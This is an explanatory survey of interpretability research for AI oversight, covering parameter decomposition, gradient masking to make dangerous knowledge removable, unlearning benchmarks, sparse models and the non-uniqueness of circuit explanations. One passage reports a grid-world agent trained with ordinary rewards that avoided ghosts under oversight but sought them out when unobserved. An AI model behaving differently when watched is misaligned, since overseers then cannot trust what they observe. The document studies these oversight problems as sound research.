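Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained themselves. They decomposed 24 weight matrices, leaving out those that convert tokens to numbers and back. About 10,000 of the resulting parts were in use, and an average of 205 of these, or 2.1%, had any importance at a given token. In separate runs, they allowed between half and four times as many parts, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, so the count does not simply reflect the limit they set.

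Many of the parts have recognisable roles. One responds to forms of the verb "to be", and another to words such as "and", "or" and "but". Most parts in the attention matrices are spread over several heads, which suggests that a search limited to whole heads could not have isolated them.

The decomposition reproduces the model only approximately. The researchers measured the loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better, and worked out how much of the original training the model had needed to reach the same loss:

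| Parts included | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

A model built only from the parts the method rates as important predicts text about as well as the original did after an eighth of its training. Late training brings only small improvements, so a modest rise in loss corresponds to a large share of the training.

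The decomposition also withstands only a weak adversary. The researchers measured the change in output by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. It was 0.83 after the adversary took 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320 steps. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance would be undesirable, because an adversary can exploit random interference that hardly ever matters in practice, but they do not know how much resistance is enough.

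The study of brackets shows why the strict test is worth the effort. After "< u , v", the model gave the closing ">" a probability of 54.7%. Removing one MLP part lowered this to 15.8%, removing another lowered it to 24.3%, and removing both lowered it to 4.6%. The model then favoured other closing symbols, such as ")", so these parts seem to determine the type of bracket.

The researchers also looked for the smallest set of parts that could make this prediction. When they switched off everything outside the set, 14 parts were enough. But that set failed completely when an adversary could switch other parts back on, and a search that allowed for the adversary found a set of 158. Switching off everything outside the set also gave misleading results about which parts the model needs. In the full model, removing the parts that write layer 1's attention output at the last token cut the probability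 of ">" to 1.5%. When the researchers removed the same parts from the 158-part set, with everything outside it switched off, the probability stayed near 100%.

The model tested here is still much smaller than the models that most need oversight. Llama-3.1-8B has about 120 times as many parameters, and a model with a trillion would have about 15,000 times as many. The 67-million-parameter model was also trained only to continue text, so testing the method on it doesn't show whether the method could find the weights behind refusals or flattery. Bushnaq and colleagues say that better adversaries and better predictions of importance may help with scaling up.

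### Editing emoticons by hand

The decomposition let Bushnaq and colleagues change one behaviour without retraining the model. They wanted the model to make every emoticon a surprised face by predicting "o" after the emoticon's first character, such as ":", without changing its predictions after colons elsewhere. They found six parts in one MLP matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon but hardly at all to the same character in other contexts.

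They picked one of the six and replaced the direction it writes:

W′ = W − (U + αu)Vᵀ

Here u is the direction that raises the score of "o", and α sets the strength. Subtracting UVᵀ removes the part's original output. The term with u also has a minus sign because the part's reading is negative at the start of an emoticon, so the two negatives cancel and the score of "o" rises.

The edit had the intended effect. To judge its side effects, the researchers measured how far the model's predictions changed on the 20 tokens before and after an emoticon, and on text elsewhere. They compared the hand edit with LoRA, a common technique that trains a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix. With ten training examples, LoRA had a better trade-off than the hand edit between the intended effect and side effects near emoticons, but a worse trade-off on other text. With 947 examples, LoRA had the better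 trade-off on both.

This is modest evidence for editing by hand, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they deliberately chose a favourable case. They also measured success only at tokens where the edited part is active, so emoticons handled by other parts would not have counted. Five other parts in the same matrix respond to emoticons. On the other hand, the LoRA edits relied on examples that the decomposition had identified. Editing by hand may be more attractive when an overseer cannot easily collect labelled examples or needs to explain exactly what changed.

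### Locations after fine-tuning

Developers often want to train only the weights that matter for a task, hoping to leave other abilities intact. This works only if the weights identified before training are still the ones that matter as training changes the model. *Navigating by Old Maps* tests that assumption on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B during fine-tuning (further training on a particular task).

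At each stage of fine-tuning, the researchers measured how much every connection between weight matrices affected the model's output. They then added up the changes since the start:

D = Σ |I_now − I_start|

where I is the effect of one connection. A high D means that the behaviour has come to depend on different connections. D rose considerably during training, even on a task about gendered pronouns that the model could already do with more than 85% accuracy. It was consistently higher for attention than for MLPs.

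The paper's explanation is that MLPs mainly store knowledge and attention mainly carries out skills, such as continuing a repeated pattern. MLPs also contain many more weights, so what they store is harder to move. This is plausible, but other differences between them could produce the same result. Sun and colleagues found that instruction training changed MLP weights more, on average, than attention weights. The two findings are compatible, because weights can change a lot without altering which connections the behaviour depends on.

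To test whether an outdated location is still useful, the researchers fine-tuned either all of Mistral-7B's weights, only 800 components they had located beforehand, or 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLPs. On arithmetic, training the located components gave better accuracy than training everything, but not substantially better than training the random ones. The benefit therefore seems to come from training fewer weights rather than from knowing which ones matter. However, located components did beat random ones when the set was larger.

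Other studies have reported big advantages for localisation, and the paper attributes this to their focus on factual knowledge, which depends mostly on the more stable MLPs. As a check, the researchers trained models to lose either biological knowledge or the ability to continue repeated patterns:

| Components trained | Biology: errors | Biology: other accuracy | Patterns: errors | Patterns: other accuracy |
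|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.5% | 46.7% | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Random | 71.6% | 44.1% | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Located beforehand | 73.6% | 45.7% | 95.5% | 36.7% |

"Errors" is the share of questions the model now gets wrong on the task it was meant to forget, and "other accuracy" is its score on general questions. Compared with random components, the located ones gained 2.0 and 1.6 points on biology but only 0.3 and 0.8 on patterns. The difference is in the direction the paper predicts, but it is small and rests on one task of each kind.

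A location that consists mostly of attention components is more likely to be out of date after fine-tuning, so an overseer needs to check it again before using it for a repair. The researchers also located components in a model that had finished training, then went back to the start and trained only those components. This raised accuracy on both arithmetic and the general questions. The result supports their view that the earlier locations failed because they were out of date, but the method has little practical use while finding which weights to train requires a full training run.

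## Choosing in training where information is stored

Developers can decide before training a model which weights each kind of data may change, so they do not have to search the trained model for the weights that hold a piece of information.

### Masking the gradient

In ordinary training, each example moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient masking multiplies each step by a number that depends on the kind of data:

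wᵢ ← wᵢ − η · mᵢ(d) · ∂L/∂wᵢ

Here L is the loss, η is the step size, and mᵢ(d) is 1 if data of kind d may change weight i and 0 if not. In the basic version, the mask affects only the update, so all the weights still contribute to the prediction.

Suppose a model answers a question with the score a + b, where a and b are weights that start at 0, and the right score is 1. If the loss is ½(1 − a − b)² and the learning rate η is 0.5, each step adds half of the remaining error to every weight that can change. Without a mask, the first step sets both weights to 0.5, so deleting a leaves half of the answer in b. If a mask freezes b at 0, a moves to 0.5, then 0.75, and on towards 1, so deleting a removes the whole answer.

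The same example shows why a missing label does not always ruin the separation. Once *a* has reached 1, the model makes no error on this question, so training on an unlabelled copy changes nothing. But if the unlabelled copy comes first, training on it puts half of the answer in *b*, and later training leaves that half there.

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced a general form of the method and called this effect absorption. In one test, they trained a language model so that predictions of the token "California" could update only the weights that write to one chosen dimension of the residual stream. The output tokens most closely aligned with that dimension also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the mask applied only to "California". Adding to the value in that dimension steered the model's text towards California. Developers of such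 a model don't have to estimate this steering direction, because they chose it before training.

### An answer key for unlearning

Researchers can also use gradient masking to test methods that look for stored information. Many unlearning methods, which try to remove particular information from a trained model, first look for the weights that hold it. To score this search, a researcher needs to know which weights actually hold the information.

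An attribution method estimates how much each component contributed to an output, but it cannot supply a known storage location to check that estimate against. If an attribution method identifies one set of neurons and an unlearning method changes another, either could be wrong. If they agree, they may share a mistaken assumption, so their agreement does not show that either is correct.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided the circle by fixing the location before the model saw the data:

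1. They took 1,200 invented people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, and divided them into six groups.
2. They gave each group its own 5% of the maskable weights, picked individually at random. The maskable weights exclude the input embeddings, the rescaling steps and the last two layers.
3. They continued the training of two open OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Text about a person could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them.
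4. They trained the last two layers to answer questions about the people, and kept those whose details the model could reproduce. Three groups were for forgetting and three for keeping.

General test scores changed little, but the masks made memorising harder. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model learned the details well enough to use them.

Boglioni and colleagues scored localisation precision with an AUROC (0.5 is chance), which measures how well signs of unlearning distinguish the weights of the groups to be forgotten from all other weights. They measured these signs in several ways, including how much a weight changed and whether the change reversed what training had planted, and reported each method's best result.

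They tested three current methods. AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME, edits MLPs in layers that earlier causal tracing had suggested. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to change. SimNPO trains the model away from the unwanted answers without looking for a location. For comparison, the researchers gave the true location to a simple method, OracleGrad, which lowers the probability of the unwanted answers and raises that of the answers to keep. These are the results for email addresses in the larger model:

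| Method | Localisation precision | Tokens of unwanted answers still correct | Probability of answers to keep | Change in general knowledge score (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1% | 1.5% | +0.2 points |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6% | 0.0% | −1.5 points |
| SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8% | 100% | −28.8 points |
| OracleGrad | 0.911 | 1.6% | 99.9% | −1.5 points |

Across both models and all four kinds of detail, none of the three current methods scored above 0.516 for precision. OracleGrad's precision was high by design, because it could change only the weights that stored the information, but it was the only method in the table that made the models forget the targeted answers without serious damage elsewhere.

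The near-chance scores partly result from the experiment's design. An edit like AlphaEdit's changes a few directions across a whole matrix, so even in the right matrix it could hardly single out weights scattered at random. The researchers also tried masks made of whole attention heads and neurons, and the models memorised about as much with these. Such masks would have given AlphaEdit a fairer test.

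### Whether the removed details come back

Boglioni and colleagues tested whether the details were really gone by retraining each model to answer questions about other invented people. They then prompted each model 200 times and counted how many of the 100 forgotten people had a detail leak at least once.

AlphaEdit and MemFlex left many email addresses recoverable this way. SimNPO left fewer, and OracleGrad the fewest. But on phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did, and the larger model leaked no phone numbers after MemFlex. Imprecise unlearning can therefore survive this simple attack.

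OracleGrad also trains differently from the other methods, so its success may not come only from knowing the location. A better control is to run the same method on an equal number of wrong weights. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had done this in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They confined facts about fictitious authors to a random 10% of the models' value vectors (the lists of numbers that individual MLP neurons write to the residual stream). Then they ran four unlearning methods on either those vectors or a different random 10%.

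Targeting the true location made no significant difference to the balance between forgetting and keeping, with any method on either model. Lee and colleagues trained the wrong vectors to reproduce the MLP outputs of a model that had never learned the facts, and this worked about as well as training the right ones.

Lee and colleagues' result weakens the case that OracleGrad did well because it targeted the right weights. It does not contradict the other study outright, because Lee and colleagues did not test whether the facts resurfaced and gave the unlearning methods no examples of what to keep. Running OracleGrad on the wrong weights in LACUNA, then applying the resurfacing attack, would help show whether the location mattered.

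### Planted and ordinary knowledge

Models probably do not normally store facts the way LACUNA's models do. Causal tracing suggests that early and middle MLPs play a large part in recalling facts, whereas LACUNA spreads each group's details evenly over attention and MLP weights in nearly every layer. AlphaEdit relies on the usual pattern, so it may do better on models that follow it than on LACUNA's.

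Boglioni and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the weights which ones had been in a mask, and it did little better than guessing (an F1 score of 0.485 against 0.438). This makes it unlikely that an unlearning method could cheat by detecting the masks, but it does not show that the model stores the details in the usual way.

LACUNA's answer key also records only where training put the details, and the model may need other weights to retrieve them. In the earlier capital-letters example, training changed only weight *a*, but setting weight *b* to 0 would also stop the capitals. A method that blocked retrieval in this way would score badly on LACUNA. That score is right if the aim is erasure, because the information would still be there, but the method might be enough for an overseer who only needs the behaviour to stop.

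Lee and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to models whose training updates every weight, and Boglioni and colleagues accept that ordinary models may not store memories in any small set of weights. A good score on LACUNA therefore does not guarantee that a method will work on an ordinary model, although a poor score is a reason to doubt that the method erases what it is meant to.

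### Capabilities that a developer can remove

Most work on gradient masking aims to make dangerous knowledge removable. A developer can already filter such material out of the training data, but then needs a second training run to offer a version with the knowledge to users such as vetted biologists. Masking can produce both versions in one run, since the developer only has to delete the weights reserved for the dangerous knowledge to make the public version.

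Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. They treated articles in three ways:

| Article | Weights used to predict it | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as another subject | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
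| Unlabelled | All | All |

Training the model to predict other subjects without the reserved weights prepares it for their deletion. After the deletion, it was worse at predicting biology articles than models trained without any such articles, probably because articles on other subjects also contain some biology. It needed 92 million tokens of biology to match a model trained on unfiltered data, while a model treated with RMU, a standard unlearning method, needed only 13 million. The loss in general performance was equivalent to training with 5% or 6% less compute.

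Earlier versions did more damage. When Cloud and colleagues deleted the virology region from a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the loss rose by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary text. They had to retrain the model briefly to repair it, and they also tried to restore its knowledge of virology with two examples. After both steps, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology text but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text.

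The largest models that any of these teams trained from scratch had 5 billion parameters. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added a small removable MLP to every layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In models with 800 million parameters, switching these modules on and off gave results close to those of five separately filtered models, using a fifth of the training compute. From 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing modules became more effective as the models grew, as did filtering. The team trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes, and one result at 5 billion did not fit the trend.

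The masking is deliberately incomplete. In the 800-million-parameter models, half the batches on a special subject also updated the shared weights, which improves performance on that subject but makes the separation less clean. A simpler method, which trains on filtered data and then adds a small adapter for each subject, did about as well when all the data had labels. Its performance fell when the researchers switched on several adapters at once, whereas the modules combined without loss.

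Roland and colleagues judged success by how well the models predicted text, and did not test whether later training to follow instructions would weaken the separation. They also warn that it may be impossible to remove a dangerous capability cleanly when it overlaps heavily with a useful one.

Masking can separate behaviours as well as knowledge. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to reach a diamond on a small grid and avoid a ghost, but the trainer could see which one it had reached in only some of the runs. In these overseen runs, they updated either a diamond module or a ghost module, depending on which the agent had reached. With 5% of runs overseen, the agent using the diamond module did about as well as agents trained by other methods with 30% overseen. An agent trained with ordinary rewards avoided ghosts under oversight but sought out nearby ones without it.

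### Missing labels and models already trained

All these methods need labels before or during training, and real labels are incomplete. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their data, the model with its modules removed predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. A model trained on filtered data predicted those subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training, because the filter let all the unlabelled material through.

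Shilov and colleagues measured the leakage directly in a model with 64 million parameters, trained on stories in English and Spanish. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, which is a leakage of 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and was lower in larger models. It may be worse between subjects that overlap, such as medicine and biological weapons, because they are harder to tell apart than languages.

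A harder problem for an overseer is that, to reserve weights for a behaviour, someone has to think of it before training starts. OpenAI could not have reserved weights for its model's habit of mentioning goblins, because nobody expected the habit to develop.

Masking also cannot move information that a model has already learned. *LACUNA* started from trained models but controlled only where the details it added were stored. For existing models, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) proposes applying an ordinary unlearning method, then training a partly randomised copy to imitate the result. The copy learns the remaining behaviour but not the knowledge that the unlearning method only hid. On artificial language and arithmetic tasks, this was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the data but used 60% to 80% as much compute as retraining.

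### Training with few non-zero weights

A developer who can't say in advance which behaviour will matter could instead make the whole model easier to search. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models to write Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This leaves each neuron with only a few connections to trace, though it doesn't assign information to any particular place.

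For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task when everything outside the circuit was held at its average value. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit from the full model severely impaired the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

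One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark, and it uses only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another classifies it as single or double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

In another circuit, the model determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

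These tasks were simple, and the researchers chose the three circuits they studied by hand because those circuits looked simple. Each took about a day's work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) went further and explained single weights. It did so for a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models, a far larger share than in ordinary ones. But one weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each, so an overseer who changes it to correct one behaviour may alter others.

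Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues have not scaled sparse models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they do not expect them ever to match the most capable models.

They suggest instead using sparse models to study ordinary ones. In a preliminary test, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with a layer-by-layer translation between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other type. The same procedure had a weaker effect when applied to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon.

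## When several explanations fit the same model

Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task, but finding one such circuit does not show that no other would serve as well. Statisticians study a similar problem under the name of identifiability. A quantity θ is identifiable if no two of its values predict the same data:

P_θ = P_θ′ only if θ = θ′

If the data consist only of sums a + b, then a and b are not identifiable, because 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both give 5, and collecting more sums will not show which pair is correct.

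An overseer with full access to a model knows its weights but still has to infer an explanation, an account of which parts produce a behaviour and by what steps. An explanation is identifiable when it is the only one that fits the evidence and the stated criteria. Researchers sometimes take identifiability for granted. *Query Circuits* (2025), for example, refers to "the true underlying circuit" of a model.

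### Different weights, same function

Many small networks are built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs, passes the sum on if it is positive and otherwise outputs 0. If the weight into a unit is 2 and the weight out of it is 3, an input of 1 adds 2 × 3 = 6 to the next layer. Multiplying the first weight by 10 and dividing the second by 10 gives 20 × 0.3, which is also 6. For any positive number c,

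w_out · max(0, w_in·x + b) = (w_out / c) · max(0, c·w_in·x + c·b)

where b is a constant that the unit adds to its input and that has to grow with the incoming weights. The two versions compute the same function for every x.

Ranking the weights by size would put the 20 near the top and the 0.3 near the bottom, even though the unit has the same effect as before. Ranking units by activation has the same problem, since the unit's activation has risen from 2 to 20. Ablating the unit lowers the sum by 6 in both versions, so the effect of ablation doesn't depend on the scaling.

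This kind of ambiguity does little harm once the overseer knows about it, because both versions refer to the same unit. Ambiguity is more serious when two explanations refer to different units or steps.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

The function XOR is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. A program can compute it by checking for A without B or B without A. It can also check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. A network can do both at once. Take four ReLU units:

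h₁ = max(0, A − B), h₂ = max(0, B − A), h₃ = max(0, A + B), h₄ = max(0, A + B − 1)

The output is ½(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2h₄), and the network answers "yes" when it is above ¼.

| A, B | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With only h₁ and h₂ kept, the output is ½ where it should be "yes" and 0 elsewhere, so every answer is right. The same is true with only h₃ and h₄. These two circuits share no units and use different methods. Of the 16 possible selections of units, six reproduce XOR, though four of those six contain a smaller selection that also works.

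In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues made a complete count of this kind for small networks they had trained. They followed the two strategies researchers use on larger models.

The first strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. This means testing every subset of the network's connections, keeping those that give the right answer on every input, and then listing the ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. There can be many, because activations are numbers and the interpreter has to choose a cut-off above which a neuron counts as true. In the table, h₃ takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2, so it looks like OR with a cut-off of 0.5 and like AND with a cut-off of 1.5. A reading counts only if the gates together still produce the right output. One network trained on XOR had 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in all.

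The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. If the algorithm first works out whether both inputs are 1, some group of neurons should carry that result. Researchers test this with a form of activation patching, in which the output has to change exactly as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms but found 159 perfect mappings between an algorithm and the network.

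These totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, since many circuits overlap and some interpretations may differ only in a detail. But two incompatible accounts are enough to make an explanation non-identifiable. The counts grew quickly with network size. They fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several functions, presumably because a circuit then has more to reproduce and the network has less spare capacity. A larger network that recognised handwritten digits also had more than one circuit that fitted.

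*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a theoretical reason to expect this. As components are added, the number of possible circuits grows much faster than the range of results they can produce. Suppose 30 components each add between −1 and 1 to a score. They have more than a billion subsets, whose totals all lie between −30 and 30, so some subsets must give almost identical totals. If the model's answer scores clearly above the alternatives, such small differences do not change it. The paper proves that some circuits with little overlap are equally faithful to the same task, but it doesn't show how often a search would find them.

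### The cost of a complete search

Nobody can repeat this count on a language model. The 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs in GPT-2 small have 2¹⁵⁶ subsets, or about 9 × 10⁴⁶, and including single neurons or connections would increase that number.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) prove limits on how much of that work a cleverer search can avoid. Finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's output on even one input is NP-hard, so every method known to guarantee an answer takes time that grows explosively with the size of the network. Finding the smallest circuit that works on every input is harder still, because checking even one candidate means ruling out failure on every input. Several kinds of approximate answer are also intractable to find in general.

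These are worst-case results about multi-layer perceptrons, which make up part of a transformer. They show that every efficient method fails on some networks, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. Trained networks may be easier to analyse.

Adolfi and colleagues also show that a less demanding search takes little computation. An overseer can look for a circuit that works and contains at least one component it can't do without. If the overseer switches on all the model's components one by one, the behaviour is absent at the start and present at the end, so at some point adding one component makes the circuit start to work. Bisection finds such a point among Llama-3-8B's nearly 460,000 MLP neurons in 19 tests. Removing that component breaks the resulting circuit, but the circuit may also include thousands of components it doesn't need.

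Researchers mostly rely on approximations to make the search practical. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) avoids part of the problem by giving each connection a degree of importance instead of deciding whether it belongs to the circuit. When an approximation returns a single circuit, the researcher still does not learn how many others would have passed the same test.

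### Matching any model to any algorithm

The second strategy also has a problem. Information in a language model is usually spread over many neurons, so researchers first transform the activations and then look for the algorithm's variables there. They usually allow only linear transformations, which amount to choosing new directions. They score the algorithm by the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

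Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if any reversible transformation is allowed. They prove that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that solves the task perfectly, given four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Each layer keeps enough information to tell every input apart.
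- Each layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

The transformation can work as a lookup table. Since each input produces a distinct pattern of activations, the transformation can identify the input, compute the algorithm's answer and set the network to a state that produces it. The algorithm is then in the transformation, and the overseer learns nothing about the network from the match. This problem goes further than the dispute over subspace patching, which concerned directions in the model's own activations.

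Some of the assumptions can fail in real models, but the experiments gave similar results. For the task of supplying the right name in sentences like the earlier one about John, Mary and the milk, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that first works out the order of the names. When the transformation was a neural network, the algorithm matched Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters that had never learned the task. It also matched models with random weights perfectly. In a separate experiment on comparing pairs of inputs, complex transformations scored more than 80% on an untrained network.

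A transformation that has memorised its training examples should fail on new ones, and this one failed when the test sentences contained names it had not seen. It worked on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test would have missed the problem. The method also didn't match every algorithm in practice. One algorithm for the comparison task stayed at about 50%, and further tests indicated that this was because the transformation was too small.

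The theorem does not apply if only linear transformations are allowed, and on the sentence task the linear score rose roughly as the model's own ability did. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), there was no known pretrained language model in which a variable with a causal role had a non-linear form. Linear transformations are therefore a reasonable starting point, but linearity is the researcher's assumption, and the match cannot confirm it. Sutter and colleagues sometimes found that a linear transformation scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear transformation may have learned some of the task.

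### Evidence from language models

The XOR result comes from tiny networks on logic puzzles, which may be a poor guide to large models. The two trends in the count also point in opposite directions for language models, which are much larger than Méloux's networks but perform far more tasks.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, made a complete count on a small part of three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. He was responding to a demonstration in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". The demonstration did not show whether all 18 neurons were needed or whether removing others would have had the same effect.

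Yavuz wrote questions that take two steps, such as one where the model has to identify Simba before it can name Scar. For each question, he picked 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question asking only the first step. This made the model prefer the first step's answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, he found two subsets with no neurons in common that were each enough to change the answer. On the *Lion King* question, 4 of the 12 neurons were enough in Qwen3-1.7B.

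The count leaves out alternatives that involve neurons other than the 12 chosen, so it may be too low. But it counts sets of neurons that can change an answer, and fewer sets may normally produce that answer. Part of the effect was also general disruption, since activations from an unrelated two-step question substantially lowered the model's preference for the right answer as well.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested how much the explanation depends on the analyst. He searched for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to supply the right name in the same kind of sentence, trying 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers matter most and how large the circuit is. The early layers ranked as most important in 47.9% of cases and the late layers in 43.6%.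 Two statements picked at random disagreed 73% of the time.

Much of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of different sizes. The median overlap was 4%, but even a circuit of 10 connections entirely contained in one of 1,000 would have an overlap of 1%. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and considered only the layers, the disagreement fell to 27%, against 38% for random circuits. But in a separate test, agreement in how the circuits behaved was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The study covers one small model and one task.

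*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also finds that circuits are not unique in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but treats this as less of a problem because different circuits can be interchangeable versions of one mechanism. It cites a case in which several pathways in a large model produce the same answer at the same time, one using the question, another worked examples and a third the model's own reasoning. None of this work covers the largest current models, but non-uniqueness clearly also occurs outside toy networks.

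### Stricter criteria

If too many explanations pass, researchers can use stricter criteria. Requiring that a circuit have no superfluous parts reduces the six circuits in the four-unit network to two. Bushnaq and colleagues' adversary, which switches supposedly unimportant parts back on, would reject the circuit of h₁ and h₂, because adding h₃ without h₄ makes it output "yes" when both inputs are 1. The circuit of h₃ and h₄ would pass, because adding h₁, h₂ or both changes none of its outputs. Together, the two criteria leave one circuit for inputs of 0 and 1.

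Stability is another possible criterion. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and proposes guarantees against such changes. A circuit that stays the same when the examples are replaced is less likely to reflect an accident of the sample. However, a stable method may pick the same one of several good explanations every time.

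Applying too many criteria may rule out every explanation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) requires circuits to recur across examples of a task and to differ from the circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs recurred, but largely because the same MLPs appeared in every task. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their task but changed from example to example.

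Developers can also change the model. Separate training runs can produce models that perform equally well but work differently inside, so even a perfect explanation of one may not apply to another. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes constraining training to limit which of these models can result. Like gradient masking, this cannot help with a model that has already been trained.

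### Whether a working change is enough

Méloux and colleagues also raise the possibility of accepting an explanation that isn't unique, as long as it predicts the model's behaviour or helps someone change it. For example, an overseer who wants more formal answers can steer with either of two equivalent directions, and may not care which one the model uses.

The four-unit network shows where this reply runs into trouble. Suppose the overseer wants the network never to answer "yes". According to one explanation, h₁ and h₂ do the work, so the overseer reverses the sign of their contributions to the output. According to the other, h₃ and h₄ do it, and the overseer reverses theirs. In every test the inputs have been 0 or 1, but after the repair the system also receives a 2:

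| A, B | Original output | h₁ and h₂ reversed | h₃ and h₄ reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 or 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2, 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Both repairs pass every test. The first also works on the new inputs, but the second leaves one fault uncorrected and creates another on an input the original network got right. Each explanation also wrongly predicts the unrepaired network's answer to one of the new inputs. If only h₁ and h₂ mattered, the network would answer "yes" to (2, 1), and if only h₃ and h₄ mattered, it would answer "no" to (2, 0). The network does both calculations and adds the results.

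Two repairs are interchangeable if the repaired models behave alike on every input the system will receive. Repaired models that behave alike in tests can still behave differently on new inputs that separate conditions that always occurred together in the tests. In the example, "the inputs differ" and "the inputs add up to one" are true in exactly the same cases as long as both inputs are 0 or 1.

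Overseers of language models have good reason to expect such inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds that a circuit taken from one variant of a task can reproduce the model's behaviour poorly on another. In Yavuz's study, the effect of patching a group of neurons carried over to rephrasings of the same question but was much weaker on other questions.

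Yavuz also describes a case in which a wrong explanation passed most of the usual checks. He found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The effect carried over to new capital questions. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the answers hardly changed. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question, so they were probably supplying a constant signal that the model needs for all of them. An overseer who saw only the zeroing results might wrongly conclude that the neurons hold the name of the capital, and try to correct a wrong one by editing them.

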